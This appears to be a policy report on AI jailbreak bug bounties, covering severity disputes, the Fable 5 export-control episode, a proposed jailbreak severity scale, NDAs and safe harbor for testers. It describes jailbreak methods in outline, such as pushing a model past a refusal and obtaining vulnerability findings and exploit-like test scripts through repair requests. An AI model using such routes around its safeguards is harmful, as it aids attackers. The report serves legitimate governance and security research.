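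The table is based on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment. A developer could test it by giving similar testers the same model under different contracts, then comparing the flaws they found and the records they kept.

Hunters disagree about what makes payment fair. Nine of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees wanted rewards to match a bug's severity, while seven thought they should reflect the hunter's effort. Paying for severity is reasonable when a company mainly wants to learn about its worst flaws, but paying for effort is better when it wants to know whether a safeguard holds, because well-documented attacks that fail are then part of what it is buying.

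A developer could first run a contest to find talented attackers, then pay them by the hour to work out why their attacks succeed. Gray Swan's route into private work makes this possible. However, ranking contestants by successful attacks favors people who break models often or quickly, and they may not be good at documenting a long search that finds nothing. Organizers could give some invitations to private work to contestants who submit the clearest records of failed attacks.

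## Disputes over whether a report is valid and how severe it is

In most AI bounties, the model's developer decides whether a report is valid, how severe the flaw is and how much to pay for it. For example, the general bounty rules that Anthropic posted on HackerOne in May 2026 let the company determine "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists, and they mention no appeal process.

### Incentives to rate a flaw low or high

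A developer saves money by rating a flaw as less severe. If it pays $10,000 for a high-severity flaw and $2,500 for a medium one, rating a borderline flaw medium saves it $7,500. It can also keep telling customers that nobody has found a severe flaw in its model.

Calling a report a duplicate saves a company even more money, and the researcher usually can't check whether it is one. In the same rules, Anthropic warned that it would probably close a report of one kind of flaw in its coding tool as a duplicate if a repair project already under way would fix the flaw. That is reasonable if the project would fix the flaw, but only Anthropic knows whether it would.

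The company also has reasons to be fair. It needs to know how dangerous a flaw is to decide how quickly to fix it, and unfair ratings drive away good researchers. Suppose a researcher sends the company two valuable reports a year, each worth $20,000 more than its reward. If an unfair downgrade makes the researcher 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the company loses an expected $8,000 in the first year, slightly more than the $7,500 it saved by downgrading the report. The prospect of this loss discourages unfair ratings only if the researcher can tell that the rating was unfair and would otherwise have come back, so it is a weaker deterrent in a one-time jailbreak contest. A researcher can also threaten to publish, unless a contract forbids it.

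Developers can argue that only they see the whole system. They can check which model wrote an answer, whether a classifier flagged it and whether other accounts are using the same technique, while an outsider may have only a screenshot. This access is a good reason for developers to supply the evidence, but a weaker reason for them to make the final decision. How much an answer would help an attacker depends on what attackers already know and can do, and an outside biologist or security engineer may judge that better than the developer's staff.

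### Fable 5 from release to shutdown

The best-documented dispute over a jailbreak's severity began outside any bounty program. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Soon afterwards, a researcher who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as cyberattacks and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general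 information already public.

Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic's claim about which model wrote the answers is plausible. Anthropic also said that a review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Outsiders could not check either claim.

Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "jailbreak". Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which Anthropic considered a familiar weakness of nearly all language models that did not affect its separate classifiers. By June 30, Anthropic was using the word more broadly and called the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then "minor".

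Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with the White House by phone. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested the model or when it first told Anthropic.

On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as exporting it to that person's home country, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this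 the first use of such powers against an AI model.

The government feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). CNAS quotes officials as saying the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called the problem a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said officials had offered only verbal evidence of it. The cause of the order is also uncertain. Anthropic attributes it to Amazon's report, while the bounty firm 0DIN blames the publicity around Pliny's claim. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says both the report and the claim reportedly alarmed officials.

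The government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement left it unclear whether the government still thought the jailbreak had been serious.

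### What Amazon's researchers had shown

Anthropic gave Amazon's paper to Katie Moussouris, who set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and asked for her opinion. She published her opinion in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, on the site of Luta Security, the company she runs. The researchers had given Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

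Moussouris concluded that nobody had bypassed the safeguards. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view Anthropic could not block this work without making the model worse at defense. Kahn presents the opposing argument that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws in other people's software.

The test scripts are also ambiguous. A convincing test of a repair runs something close to the original attack and checks that it fails, so the same script can demonstrate the attack on unrepaired software. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block, which rates finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk, but developing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse. The same script could fall into either category,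 depending on who wanted it and why.

In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

This is strong evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because known and planted flaws may be much easier to find than the ones that worried the government. A better test would try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

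Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, but Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which is roughly the drawback she had warned about. By September, the company had relaxed its restrictions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new model lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was part of what had preceded a worldwide shutdown less than three months earlier, in June.

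### Different ratings and different interests

Almost everyone who rated the Fable 5 jailbreaks had something to gain from the answer.

| Party | Assessment | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny | Got past Fable 5's restrictions | A reputation for breaking new models quickly |
| Amazon | Serious enough for its chief executive to discuss with the White House | Sells access to Claude but also develops competing models |
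| US government | A risk to national security | Would share the blame for an attack; already on bad terms with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Minor, and limited to routine defensive work | Sales and its reputation for safety |
| Moussouris | Not a bypass of the safeguards | Runs a firm that helps companies handle vulnerability reports; had earlier worked to exempt defensive work from export controls |
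| 0DIN | Eleven jailbreaks that it already knew of worked | Sells tools that test models for jailbreaks |

An assessor's interest in the outcome does not make its assessment wrong. 0DIN's count, for instance, reflects well on Anthropic. 0DIN ran its catalog of known jailbreaks against successive models, and 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the shutdown cut the Fable 5 test short. But in such a count, a jailbreak that produces a rude poem counts the same as one that produces a working attack.

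About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. The letter doesn't independently confirm the severity of Amazon's finding, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

A sound review can fail to settle a dispute when one side chose the reviewer, and here the choice itself was disputed. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to Willison (2026). Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have helped bring on the controls. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether the administration was acting on objective security concerns.

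The government had also treated a rival's model differently. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, and no export controls followed. That jailbreak was broader than the one Anthropic described. The comparison is imperfect because officials were mainly worried about the abilities of the model behind Fable 5, and a broad jailbreak of a less capable model could be less dangerous.

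Even people who agree on the facts can reach opposite decisions. Suppose shutting down a model would cost Anthropic and its customers $100 million, and leaving it online creates some chance of an attack that does $5 billion in damage. A shutdown is worthwhile if that chance is above 2%. An official who estimates it at 3% will want a shutdown, while an engineer who estimates it at 1% will consider it unjustified.

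### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

When the controls ended, Anthropic said there was no agreed way for developers to decide which jailbreaks were urgent or for governments to decide when to act. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published the details in early July. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, has four axes and covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

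| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It adds nothing (scoring stops) | It does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn a known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
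| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

The scorer starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 ("informational") and scoring stops. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores, and the total gives a level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, a critical jailbreak is 27 times as serious as a low one.

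Without the stop at zero, a jailbreak that produced only textbook material could still add up points for being public, easy to use and effective on many tasks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's examples include such a case. A jailbreak that yields a harmless demonstration from common tutorials rates CJS-0, while a public prompt that switches off safe behavior across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4.

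The total of the four scores sets a minimum severity level, which a reviewer may raise but not lower. A reviewer may raise it if the output is especially dangerous, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or if several jailbreaks are worse in combination than separately. The rule prevents a company from accepting all four scores and then lowering the level because it feels too high.

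Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public knowledge in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model just before then and it had found the flaw when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained something valuable, so the jailbreak would have been severe. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

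By this logic, the examples in Amazon's report would probably rate CJS-0, because much weaker models could do the same work. The government had treated the same report as grounds for an emergency order. A shared scale might have made the disagreement clearer, but the two sides would still have had to agree whether to score the examples or everything the technique might unlock.

### Weaknesses in the scoring

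The draft does not assign the scoring to anyone outside the developer or provide an appeal. This matters most for capability gain, where a score of zero ends the process. The ban on lowering a total does little to protect a researcher if the company can get the same result by choosing zero. Small differences on the other axes also add up. If one scorer rates a jailbreak one point higher than another does on each axis, their totals will be four points apart, which could put the jailbreak in different levels.

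The timing of an assessment can also change its result, because Anthropic measures a jailbreak's capability gain against the tools available at the time. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak in March that lets a model find flaws no other tool can find. If the developer assesses it in June, after a rival has released an equally capable model, the gain may have fallen to zero. The developer would then give the report a lower severity rating, and perhaps pay a smaller bounty, because of its own delay. To avoid this, the developer could score each report against the tools available on the day it arrived, and score it again later to decide how urgent a fix still is.

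The baseline for judging severity is changing quickly. Tech Brew reported that a Chinese model matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests just as the controls on Fable 5 ended. In November, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) published results from the testing company Scale AI on 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

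If a free model gives an equally useful answer, jailbreaking a closed model to get it adds little danger, and blocking that answer mostly inconveniences defenders. This is a good argument for a moving baseline. But Oathout and colleagues counted forbidden answers, which can differ greatly in quality, so a scorer still has to compare the two models' answers.

A moving baseline also lets developers cite each other's flaws to lower the severity scores of their own. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and each model has a jailbreak that helps people attack hospitals. Each company can point out that attackers could use the other's model, so both jailbreaks score zero, even though attackers have gained a dangerous tool they lacked the day before. Scorers could avoid this by excluding from the baseline any tool available only through another unfixed jailbreak, though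 the draft's examples do not cover such cases.

If rewards depended on the rating, the discoverability axis would reward researchers for publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed. A jailbreak kept secret at the company's request can score zero on that axis, while a published one gets the full score. This makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, because a public jailbreak is more urgent. Anthropic has not said that it will tie rewards to the scale, and it could leave discoverability out if it does.

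Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave companies a common way to describe severity, but many then used the scores alone to decide what to fix first. The scores barely reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether it affects an important system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that includes such factors. The proposed scale has a similar gap because none of its four axes covers where the model is used.

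Resilient Cyber also warns that people will doubt a scale owned by the companies it rates. It suggests a neutral host such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members of that project. Developers would therefore still influence the scale if it moved to OWASP, but so would government agencies, banks and universities.

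### The scale and the HackerOne program since July

Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft in late November 2026. The company had already used it publicly in its September description of Fable 5.1, with no outside body to confirm its ratings. Other groups were using different methods. Oathout and colleagues, for example, score how harmful a request is separately from how harmful the answer is, and they also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

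Anthropic's descriptions of the top severity level also differ. Its June 30 example was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Its July example is a public prompt that works across many kinds of attack, with no mention of actual damage. The July version is more useful because a company should want to act before damage occurs.

When Anthropic opened its HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks, it said it was also creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. In its announcements, Anthropic invites researchers to submit potential jailbreaks for review but does not give a price list, acceptance criteria or a way to appeal. There also seems to be no public count of reports received, accepted or paid for. The company's general bounty rules are a poor guide to this program because in May they still excluded jailbreaks and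 directed people to an email address.

A useful report would give the number of submissions at each level of the scale, how often reviewers raised a level, and how many submissions scored zero on capability gain. Without those figures, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the scale has changed any decisions.

### Disputes at other companies

Software companies have similar disputes, usually over less money and with less publicity. One company withdrew its offer to someone Fulton and colleagues interviewed by calling the report "informational", which is also the new scale's label for CJS-0.

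A low rating is often correct, though, and people who find flaws have their own reasons to exaggerate. The maintainers of curl rejected most of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model had "confirmed". They had no bounty to avoid paying and no obvious reason to protect their pride, since they published the result.

These cases show how a dispute can arise, but not how often companies get ratings wrong. The public mostly hears about disputes when somebody is angry enough to complain or when the consequences are enormous, as with Fable 5. It doesn't hear about researchers who accept an unfair rating or companies that pay for a doubtful report without objecting. The published totals would look the same whether companies were wrong about 2% or 20% of the reports they reject.

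The Fable 5 case also can't show that Anthropic judges reports more harshly than other developers do. Anthropic has sometimes used its discretion in participants' favor, as when it paid two extra teams after its public demo in 2025. It also published far more about the June dispute than companies usually do about a rejected report, partly because it needed to persuade the government.

### Outside panels, appeals and published decisions

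CNAS proposes that two American bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, run a standing process for serious jailbreaks. The two bodies would reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and rate it for universality, depth, "unlocks" and diffusion. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an agent's extended work. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting material is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

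Trying the attack on other models would have answered an important question about Amazon's report before the shutdown instead of after it. The plan's weakness is that the government was a party to that dispute. A panel with one member chosen by the developer, one by the researcher and a third by those two would be harder to dismiss as partisan. It would need confidential access to the developer's logs to check claims such as Anthropic's that another model wrote the answers.

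Most disputes are too small to justify a panel of experts, so a bounty also needs a cheap appeal process. The appeals in Gray Swan's first large contest show that this can work when the goals are specific. To discourage hopeless appeals, a program could require a deposit and return it to those who win. If a successful appeal would add $7,500 to a reward and the deposit is $500, appealing is worthwhile for anyone with more than about a 6% chance of winning. Researchers with little money might still hesitate, so the program could allow each person one appeal a year without a deposit.

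Companies can prevent some disputes by settling the standard in advance. Oathout and colleagues advise testers and developers to agree on what counts as a violation before testing starts. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* goes further and sets out automated tests for particular kinds of forbidden answer. Before submitting a report, researchers can run a model's answer through a test to see whether it reaches the passing score, which is 70% on at least some of the tests. This makes acceptance predictable, but a visible test also encourages people to tailor answers to the grader, as participants did in Anthropic's first bounty. A hidden second test or a human reviewer would still be needed to catch those answers.

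The financial conflict of interest is the easiest to remove. If a developer commits a fixed sum for the year and divides it among accepted reports according to severity, a low rating changes how the money is divided but not how much the developer spends. The developer would still have a reason to avoid embarrassing ratings. Researchers would know less about what a finding would earn and would have a reason to want their rivals' reports rejected.

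Companies would find it harder to choose ratings that spare them embarrassment if they had to publish and explain their decisions. A short entry for each decision could give the kind of harm, the score on each axis, the tools used as the baseline and the date, without revealing the technique. Researchers could then cite earlier decisions in an appeal. If a jailbreak still works, the company could delay the entry until it has a fix.

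None of this reveals mistakes in cases that nobody appeals. To find those, a developer could let outsiders review a random sample of its rejections. Suppose it has rejected 1,000 reports and a panel checks 30 without finding an error. The developer could then be 95% confident that no more than about 9% of the rejections were wrong. If the panel checked 300 and found no errors, that limit would fall below 1%. At an hour per report, the smaller sample would take 30 hours of expert time and the larger one 300.

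## Non-disclosure terms and legal risk for participants

Participants in the best-paid jailbreak bounties have usually signed NDAs that prevent them from asking other experts to look at a jailbreak they think the developer rejected unfairly. People who test models outside a program haven't signed an NDA, but they could lose their accounts and, in some cases, face legal action.

### What participants agree to keep secret

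OpenAI says the NDA for its GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Completions are the model's answers. The company used the same wording for its ChatGPT agent contest in 2025 and again in its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025). The permanent program it opened in July 2026 also requires an NDA. The announcements mention no end date or exceptions, though the contract itself may include them.

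Taken literally, the clause covers much more than working jailbreaks. "Findings" could include a participant's opinion that the safeguards are weak, and "communications" would include an email in which OpenAI explains why it rejected a report. OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only through its private campaigns, so participants normally have to sign an NDA to get paid for one.

The general bounty rules that Anthropic posted in May 2026 are more open. They support researchers' right to publish, but researchers must not tell anyone that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission, and the rules set no deadline for that. Researchers may also report similar flaws to other companies, and Anthropic asked them to do so in an earlier policy. However, the May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, and participants in Anthropic's private jailbreak bounty sign a separate NDA.

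Bounty platforms add their own disclosure rules. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, updated in July 2026, a report in a program with the default setting becomes public within 30 days of a request to disclose it if the company has resolved the flaw and nobody objects. Rejected reports and duplicates can be published only if both sides agree. If a company ignores a request for 180 days despite regular reminders, the researcher may publish, unless the program's own policy forbids it. Because this last resort applies only when the company doesn't answer, a company can block publication by refusing the request.

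Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* make every submission, including duplicates and out-of-scope reports, confidential unless the program's brief sets different terms. Researchers also assign the rights in their results to Bugcrowd, and those who break its rules can forfeit rewards from current and future programs. Bugcrowd advises anyone who wants to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw to report it directly to the company, but this helps only if the researcher knows in advance that the company will consider the flaw out of scope.

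By default, another platform, Federacy, lets researchers publish once the flaw is fixed, once they have permission, or 90 days after they submit the report, whichever comes first, according to its *What is a Disclosure Policy?*.

| Terms | When secrecy ends | May a researcher publish a rejected report? | May a researcher warn another developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | No announced date | No announced exception | No announced exception |
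| Anthropic's general bounty, which excludes jailbreaks | When Anthropic confirms in writing | Only with Anthropic's agreement | Yes, about similar flaws in that developer's services |
| HackerOne, default setting | Within 30 days of a request, if the company has fixed the flaw and nobody objects | Only if both sides agree | No general exception |
| HackerOne, private program | No date by default | Not by default | No general exception |
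| Bugcrowd, if the brief is silent | When the company consents | Only if the company consents | No general exception |
| Federacy, default setting | After a fix, with permission, or after 90 days | After 90 days | After 90 days at the latest |

Contracted testers usually work under similar restrictions. Bugcrowd makes nondisclosure the default for one of its penetration-testing services. When OpenAI invited experts to its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told them that projects often involved NDAs or stayed confidential indefinitely.

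### The case for secrecy and its limits

If someone publishes a prompt that makes ChatGPT answer all five of OpenAI's biological questions, anyone with an account can use it. OpenAI may need weeks to train a defense, and the defense may be only partial. The prompt may also work on other companies' models, as many of the prompt injections from Gray Swan's contests did.

Publishing a jailbreak also helps defenders less than publishing a software flaw does. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. A company that learns of a flaw in its web server can install a patch or switch the server off. But ordinary users of a chatbot can't repair it, so the developers of the affected models most need the exact prompt.

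The model's answers may need to stay secret even longer than the prompt, because instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous even after every chatbot has stopped giving them. OpenAI also has good reason to keep its five questions secret if it wants to reuse them.

These arguments justify keeping working prompts, dangerous answers and test questions secret. They are much weaker reasons to hide that someone found a universal jailbreak in a particular model in May and that OpenAI fixed it in August. Those facts would tell an attacker little, and Anthropic has published similar ones about its own bounties. The arguments also don't justify hiding how long the company took to reply or why it rejected a report. If an email quotes a dangerous prompt, the participant can remove the quotation before publishing the rest.

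An NDA could let participants publish rejected reports that the company considers harmless, but not every report it declines to pay for. If OpenAI rejects a report because the answers would not help an attacker, it has little reason to say that publishing them would be dangerous. But a duplicate report, or one with answers to only four of the five questions, may contain a jailbreak that still works.

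Bugcrowd also defends NDAs on the grounds that they let it bring hackers to organizations that would not accept public disclosure. This may well be true of a hospital inviting outsiders to attack its systems for the first time, but the argument is weaker for OpenAI, which has run a public bounty since 2023.

### The criticism that bounties buy silence

In the 1990s, many security researchers published full details of flaws because companies often ignored private reports. Companies complained that publishing the details helped attackers, and the two sides compromised on coordinated disclosure.

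In a 2025 talk, Kendra Albert argued that paid bounties have undermined this bargain. According to *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, by security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), Albert said the contracts silence researchers while still allowing companies to leave flaws unfixed. Albert also said that some of these restrictions are unenforceable and called on platforms to ban agreements that require non-disclosure. Schneier had warned in 2007 that coordinated disclosure is a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

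The criticism was already familiar in software. Schneier (2020), in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, drew on an investigation by the trade publication CSO. Schneier reported that one source, Katie Moussouris, a former chief policy officer of HackerOne, called the platforms' treatment of disclosure a "perversion". Another source, Jonathan Leitschuh, complained that the platforms did not hold companies to a 90-day deadline and seemed to be trying "to buy researcher silence".

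Leitschuh found a serious flaw in the video-calling software Zoom, turned down a bounty because of its non-disclosure terms, and disclosed the flaw publicly. ProPrivacy reports that Zoom agreed to remove the component that made the attack possible only after a public backlash. Zoom might have removed it eventually anyway, but Leitschuh could not have put the same pressure on the company if he had accepted the terms.

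In *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it?*, the security researcher Wladimir Palant (2018) suspected that some companies choose private programs because they do not intend to fix most of the flaws people find. A company might fix five severe flaws a year and leave the rest, he wrote, which would look terrible in public. Palant was an outsider guessing at companies' motives. Private programs also receive far fewer invalid reports, which is reason enough for an honest company to prefer them.

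OpenAI generally does not take part in bounties when it finds flaws in other organizations' software, according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*. It prefers to email their security teams or report the flaws privately on GitHub. Whatever the reason, this helps OpenAI avoid the kind of terms it asks its own bounty participants to accept.

Payment totals and disclosure policies are poor guides to how much secrecy the contracts cause. OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, but that figure doesn't show how many finders could publish. Piao and colleagues found disclosure guidelines in 56% of the vendor policies that mentioned AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that nine allowed public disclosure, but they found little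 evidence that AI developers make reports public.

### Two reports of leaked ChatGPT data

In May 2025, a researcher who uses the name requilence (2025) asked an OpenAI model to transcribe long recordings and got back text that looked like answers to other users. The researcher avoided OpenAI's bounty because of its non-disclosure terms and emailed the company instead. After 47 days with only an automated reply, requilence published a warning that described how serious the flaw was but not how to reproduce it.

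OpenAI answered the next morning. Recordings above a certain length had reached the model as empty requests, and the model had made up the text. OpenAI had already fixed the bug. The researcher then noticed that the figures in one supposedly leaked financial report did not match public records, and apologized for the mistake.

*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a ChatGPT answer that seemed to contain a stranger's medical information, which Uzonyi reported through OpenAI's bug bounty. Reviewers closed the first report as "not reproducible" and marked a second as a duplicate. OpenAI then reviewed the case again, said it had validated and fixed an underlying problem, rated it critical and paid $2,000. At first, it authorized Uzonyi to say publicly only that he had submitted a report and received an award.

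Uzonyi's account has since appeared on Bugcrowd, marked as disclosed. It contradicts itself on whether OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user, so readers still can't tell whether ChatGPT leaked a patient's records or invented them.

The first case supports giving a company time to reply, because publication alarmed people about a leak that had not happened. It also supports setting a deadline, since OpenAI sent no explanation for almost seven weeks and then replied within a day of the warning. In the second case, the company had logs that the researcher lacked. OpenAI could have published a short explanation to reassure or warn users without revealing anyone's medical details.

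### Legal risks for outside testers

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what someone testing for jailbreaks tries to do. The developer's monitoring may be unable to distinguish a researcher from an attacker, because both send forbidden requests. If each request carried a 1% chance of a ban, someone who needed to send 100 would have a 63% chance of losing the account before finishing.

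Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers' accounts. A ban can end a study even if nobody sues, because the researcher loses access to the model. People who study open-weight models on their own computers don't face this problem.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, restricts unauthorized access to computers. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the law for "good faith" security research, according to CyberScoop. But this policy covers only federal prosecutors, so it doesn't prevent companies from suing or protect researchers from other countries' laws. It is also unclear whether testing a chatbot for biased mortgage advice counts as security research.

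Joining a bounty does not always remove legal risk. The Parallax's *Bug bounties have bugs of their own* describes a participant who went public about a company's attempts at intimidation. Tripwire points out that some programs tell hunters to obey all applicable laws without giving them the authorization that would make their testing lawful. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the vendor policies that did not mention AI had a section on legal compliance, and three quarters of those sections named no particular law.

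Evidence of some flaws can itself be illegal. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, a researcher may be committing a crime by saving one, even to show it to the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems explain what to do in such cases.

### Safe harbor for good-faith testing

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal led by Shayne Longpre, recommends that developers voluntarily offer a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue people who do public-interest research in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, it promises not to terminate their accounts.

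The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not have "sole discretion" to decide who is acting in good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic had at the time. Otherwise, the company might withdraw protection from a researcher who embarrasses it. The proposal does not require companies to tolerate everyone who claims to be a researcher.

Piao and colleagues found safe-harbor clauses in 67% of vendor policies that mention AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others. But the clauses can be weak. In May 2026, Anthropic's clause still depended on the company's "sole determination" of good faith, although Anthropic said it would generally presume good faith if people followed its rules. The company promised not to take legal action but did not promise to leave accounts open. Anthropic's program excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the clause protects people who look for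 them.

In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard safe harbor for AI research, which companies can adopt instead of writing their own. HackerOne says that disagreements about good faith under its older standard for software should be resolved by looking to common practice in security research. That is fairer than relying on the opinion of the company that adopted the standard, though someone still has to decide what common practice is. The AI safe harbor field was blank in HackerOne's May 2026 record of Anthropic's bounty, which suggests that Anthropic had not adopted the AI safe harbor by then.

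A promise to protect testers' accounts is harder to keep, because someone trying to make a weapon could also claim to be doing research. Anthropic already requires participants in its general bounty to use a HackerOne email address and label their requests. A developer could use similar labels to exempt registered jailbreak testers from automatic bans while still blocking dangerous answers. But people who need to stay anonymous would still be subject to the ordinary terms of service.

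### Coordinated flaw disclosure and FLARE-AI

In 2025, Longpre and a large group of researchers extended the safe-harbor proposal into a case for coordinated disclosure of all kinds of AI flaws, including biased or harmful answers as well as security holes. They called for standard report forms, legal protection for people who file reports, and a way to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

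AI models often share weaknesses. If one jailbreak works on four companies' models and the finder tells only one company, the other three remain exposed. Longpre and colleagues found that companies do not normally pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to contact every developer separately. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, and suggest that competition gives them a reason not to.

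To address this, the group published FLARE-AI, a free reporting system, in 2026. Users first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting a normal report. Otherwise, it shows only the questions that fit the case, and only six fields are required.

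The finder can download the finished report without giving a name, and by default the system does not store a copy. The finder can also send the report to several developers, government agencies and incident databases at once. The recipients' software can read and sort the reports automatically.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organizations that advised on the design of FLARE-AI, and several of those organizations have agreed to connect to it. This is promising, but it doesn't yet show that people report more flaws or that developers fix them faster, and Longpre and colleagues leave both questions for future research. FLARE-AI also can't help a bounty participant whose NDA forbids sending the report to anyone else.

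### Alternatives to open-ended secrecy

The simplest change would be to put a time limit on non-disclosure. OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, required researchers to wait for permission to publish, but the company aimed to give it within 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). A fixed deadline puts pressure on the company, but it could also lead to the publication of a jailbreak prompt that still works. If researchers have to wait for a fix instead, they may never get to publish, especially if the model is open-weight.

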